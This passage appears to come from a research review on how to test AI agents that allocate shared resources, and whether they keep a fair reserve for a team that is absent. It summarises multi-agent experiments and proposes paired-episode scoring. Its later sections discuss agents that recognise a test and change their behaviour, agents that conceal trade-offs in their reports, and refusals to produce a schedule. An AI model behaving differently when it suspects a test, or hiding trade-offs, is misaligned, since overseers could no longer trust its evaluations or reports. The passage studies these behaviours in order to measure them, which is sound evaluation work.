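Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which this begins. Four copies of a model each had to keep one user supplied with electricity and could draw on a shared store. The copies couldn't communicate. All three models tested preserved the store as long as demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the store could renew, and within five to seven rounds the store had fallen below the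 level at which it refills fastest.

This outcome was avoidable despite the scarcity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the store if they valued service in the next round 95% as much as service now. The agents behaved like users who cared much less about the future.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. Each group picked apples from trees that regrow only while some apples remain, alongside a program that harvested without restraint. The people left more apples and trees than the agents did, whether or not group members could talk to one another, though talking helped the agents. The researchers suggest that people tended to spare the last apples on a tree while the agents took them. GPT-4 is now an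 old model, so the gap may have narrowed.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write and vote on rules for a fishery. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the rules hardly helped, and only 2.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When groups started with 100 units of savings, 27.5% lasted. A reserve set aside beforehand therefore helped agents that had failed to restrain themselves.

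Rehm also had agents vote on a law to remove a member of the group. When a preview named the member who would have to leave immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody, 55% were. Harm to an absent principal also often comes later and falls on someone nobody has named.

Agents are selfish in some games but generous in others. In a *public-goods game*, players choose how much to give to a pool that benefits everyone, and people usually give less as the game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that seven of eleven models gave more at the end than at the start, and only one gave less. So a developer can't infer from an agent's generosity in one game that it will hold back in another.

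Groups of agents can also leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents choose between two servers, each agent with one job to finish before a deadline. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In a controlled version of this situation, two models never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions unless the researchers told them that it might recover.

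The researchers then gave the agents proof of the recovery. With one round left, nine agents still had jobs to finish, and all of them saw a record showing that the recovered server had just served a request. It could take six more jobs and the other server could take two. If m agents chose the recovered server and b chose the other, the group finished

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs, so it could finish eight at most. Five models averaged between 4.9 and 6.0. In four of them, nearly every agent chose the recovered server, which left the other one idle. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the recovered server, the group would have averaged 7.4.

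Two of the models improved when each agent also saw a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.0 jobs to 7.25, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 5.0 to 7.25. When all the agents in a group saw the same number, Sol did worse than with no number.

Agents that choose separately from the same information can overuse or underuse a shared resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, with probabilities matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it 26 to 31% of the time. The experiment was small, and the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in ways other than model size.

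The institute's agent controls all the machines, so it doesn't have to guess what other allocators will do. These experiments are therefore of little use for predicting how much it would reserve, but they are relevant to how it releases a reserve. If it tells every team's agent at once that some machines are free, those agents may all request the same ones. If its status page still shows the machines as reserved, perhaps nobody will ask for them. Offering each machine to a particular team would avoid both problems.

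### Allocating work and equipment over time

In the benchmark by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, a single model makes all the decisions. Over about 100 rounds, it assigns tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The benchmark treats each task as a benefit to its recipient, much like paid work. The allocator's score is

(1 − Gini coefficient) × return,

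where the Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 if one recipient gets nearly all of them. The return is the number of tasks completed successfully, relative to the computing they used.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: give tasks to the recipients with the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
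| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best of 20 models | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 at high effort, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most models favoured the strongest recipients at the expense of equality. The models were at a disadvantage against the rules because they could see only the last three turns of their history when making each choice.

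The two best scores came from rules that treated people in opposite ways, so a combined score can't show whether anyone was neglected. A test of whether agents reserve options should report the absent team's share separately. In this benchmark, all 12 recipients are available from the start and new tasks keep arriving, so the allocator can make up for earlier neglect and never has to hold anything back.

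The closest existing test of a reserve is *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which an agent runs a camping equipment rental shop for 200 days. The agent receives about 1,100 advance booking requests, and other customers walk in without booking. The agent can limit how much equipment walk-in customers may take on each date, which works like a protection level.

Huang and colleagues tested seven models in two simulated seasons, running each model once per season. Several did worse than a simple written rule, and only the best model beat the rule in both seasons. Some agents promised equipment without allowing time for its return and cleaning. Others set limits so strict that they turned away customers who would have brought the equipment back in time.

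The agent's only aim is to maximise the value of the business, so a later customer matters only as a source of income. The simulation therefore can't show whether an agent would keep a fair share for a principal whose work adds little value.

### Paired episodes

An agent could do well on all of these tests and still give away every machine the robotics team needs, because none of them measures the loss to a person who never speaks. Most of them also test each decision against only one future, so a poor choice of reserve can still look good.

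A better test would follow each decision into two futures:

1. Before the agent acts, the tester fixes what the robotics team will need if it returns.
2. The agent gets the same information and choices as in the proposed training simulator.
3. When the agent commits to a schedule, the software saves the situation and makes two copies.
4. In one copy, the robotics team returns with its claim. In the other, it never appears.
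5. The agent continues separately in each copy, where it can release any days that remain.

The agent sets aside options before the copies diverge, so it can't tailor the reserve to either outcome. Ezaki and colleagues similarly started two versions of a decision from the same history and showed the record of a successful request in only one.

The tester has to fix the team's need in advance for the scores to be comparable. Wang and colleagues, who trained allocation policies against an adversary, point out that if later requests depend on what the agent has done, the best possible result in hindsight differs from one policy to another. If the tester brought the team back only when the agent had reserved nothing, every agent would look bad, including one that had followed the best possible rule.

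### A scored example

The original compute example would make a poor test, because reserves of 40 to 60 days give nearly the same average total. Suppose instead that the robotics team will claim 60 machine-days if its field trial succeeded and none if it failed. A day is still worth 3 to the robotics team and 1 to the present teams. If the robotics team doesn't appear, the agent learns this partway through the schedule, and any reserved days it returns promptly are worth 0.5 each to the present teams.

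The hindsight optimum is 220 if the team makes its claim and 100 if it doesn't. The table shows how far five agents fall short of it:

| What the agent does | Loss if the team claims 60 days | Loss if it never appears | Average loss if a claim has a 50% chance | Average loss if a claim has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 120 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Reserves 30, releases promptly | 60 | 15 | 37.5 | 19.5 |
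| Reserves 60, releases promptly | 0 | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Reserves 60, never releases | 0 | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Grants the present teams nothing | 40 | 100 | 70 | 94 |

Looking only at episodes in which the team returns, or only at those in which it doesn't, would mislead the tester. The agent that grants the present teams nothing would seem better than the one that reserves 30 days if the team always returned, while the agent that grants everything would seem perfect if it never did.

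The best reserve is 60 days if the chance of a claim is 50%, and none if it is 10%. Even an agent that chooses the best reserve each time loses 15 on average in the first case and 12 in the second, because it can't know whether a claim will come. The tester should subtract these amounts so that the score counts only avoidable losses. An agent that always reserves 60 days and releases them promptly has an avoidable loss of 0 in the first case and 15 in the second.

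The average loss doesn't show how the agent treats the absent team, so the tester should also report how much of the team's need the reserve could meet, counting only days the team could use before its deadline. At a 10% chance, the agent with the lowest average loss leaves the team nothing. Guaranteeing the team 20 days in any case would raise the average loss from 12 to 17. The institute's managers could then decide whether the guarantee was worth the extra loss.

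The tester measures timely release by recording how long the agent takes to return the reserved days once it knows the team won't need them. In the example, prompt release halves the loss from an unused reserve of 60 days.

To judge whether the agent asks when it should, the tester can compare the value of an answer with the loss from waiting. Counting questions would be a poor measure, because an agent could score well by pestering everyone. If the team is certain to reply honestly before the agent commits, the answer is worth 15 at a 50% chance and 12 at a 10% chance. The agent should ask in both cases if waiting loses 10, and in neither if it loses 20. In some other episodes the team shouldn't reply, so that the tester can see what the agent does when it gets no answer.

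The last measure is whether the agent discloses the trade-off. It should write a short report when it commits, before it knows which future it is in. In a good report, the agent states that the robotics team hasn't answered, how many days the schedule leaves for that team, and who loses if the forecast is wrong. Another model can judge the reports. Xie and colleagues used one to look for concealment, without telling it which model it was judging. They checked 50 of its judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

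### Changing one fact at a time

An agent that always reserved 60 days could do well on some episodes by luck. To find out whether it responds to the situation, the tester can change one fact and see whether the reserve moves as it should. Everything else in these comparisons is as in the scored example:

| Fact that changes | Version that calls for less | Best reserve | Version that calls for more | Best reserve |
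|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a report that the trial failed | Right 90% of the time | 0 | Right 60% of the time | 60 |
| Value of each late day, if a claim has a 10% chance | 3 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Value of each returned day, if a claim has a 25% chance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 |
| When the team could return, if a claim has a 50% chance | After day 8 | 20 | After day 4 | 60 |

The first row assumes that the trial was equally likely to succeed or fail before the report arrived. A reliable report of failure leaves only a 10% chance of a claim, which is too low to justify a reserve. An unreliable one leaves a 40% chance. An agent that treats every forecast as certain would give the machines away in both cases.

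In the last row, the agent also has to reserve the right days. If the team might return after day 4, the agent has to keep all ten machines free for the last six days.

Other changes should not affect how much the agent reserves. The robotics team's need is the same whether a user mentions the team in the request or it appears only on a staff list. In Rehm's experiment, agents voted much more readily for a removal that named nobody, so the tester should run both versions. If the reserve shrinks when nobody mentions the team, the agent is responding to the reminder and would probably overlook a team that nobody thought to mention.

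### Ruling out other explanations

An agent that leaves a small reserve may be neglecting someone, or it may just be bad at scheduling. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with three scores. The first measures how a model trades off two conflicting aims, such as efficiency and equality. The second measures how consistent its choices are, and the third measures whether it can do the same or a very similar task with only one clear aim. A tester could similarly give the agent everyone's exact needs, including the robotics team's, and ask for the largest total. If the agent fails, its reserves in the main test reveal little about its priorities.

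A moderate reserve may also come from general caution. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tested models that had to reallocate a company's resources after hearing from advisers who disagreed. The more a model engaged with the conflicting views, the more hedged its decisions were. A model with this habit might reserve 30 days whenever it sees signs of disagreement, whatever the odds. The tester can check for this with episodes in which the robotics team has already said it needs nothing, so the agent should grant all 100 days.

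Some agents may refuse to produce a schedule. The tester should score a refusal as granting nothing, because excluding it would make the agent look better than it was. In one version of their experiment, Ezaki and colleagues did this by counting Claude Opus 5.5's 72 refusals, out of 216 requests, as decisions to wait.

An agent may also hold back because it recognises the test. If a team is conspicuously missing in every episode, the agent may guess what the tester wants. The tester can make this less likely by placing the decision among ordinary scheduling work and including many episodes in which everyone has replied. The paired design also limits the benefit of guessing, because an agent that assumes the missing team always comes back will lose points by reserving 60 days even when the chance of that is 10%.

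To check whether suspicion of being tested still affects the results, the tester can tell the agent in half of the episodes that the schedule is only a simulation. If the agent reserves more in those episodes, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to what it would do at work. If it reserves the same amount in both halves, it may have suspected a test throughout, so the tester should also search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion.

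The simulated team can distort the results too. Scores in Muses-Bench fell when a weaker model played the participants, so it would be safer to use ordinary code to set what the robotics team needs and when it replies. Each model should also run in more than one harness, and more than once in each. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same conflict in two harnesses, it interfered in only one of them in 18% of cases.

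The scores will be easier to interpret if the institute also tests a written rule and some experienced human schedulers on the same episodes. A rule with the correct odds and values shows how much arithmetic alone can achieve. The human results show what the institute could expect without the agent. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), human experts did much better than the models at managing a simulated company's finances with the same tools. Model size predicted the results poorly, and one small model scored 4.9 times as high as a model from the same family with over 40 times as many parameters. An institute should therefore test the exact model and software it plans to use.
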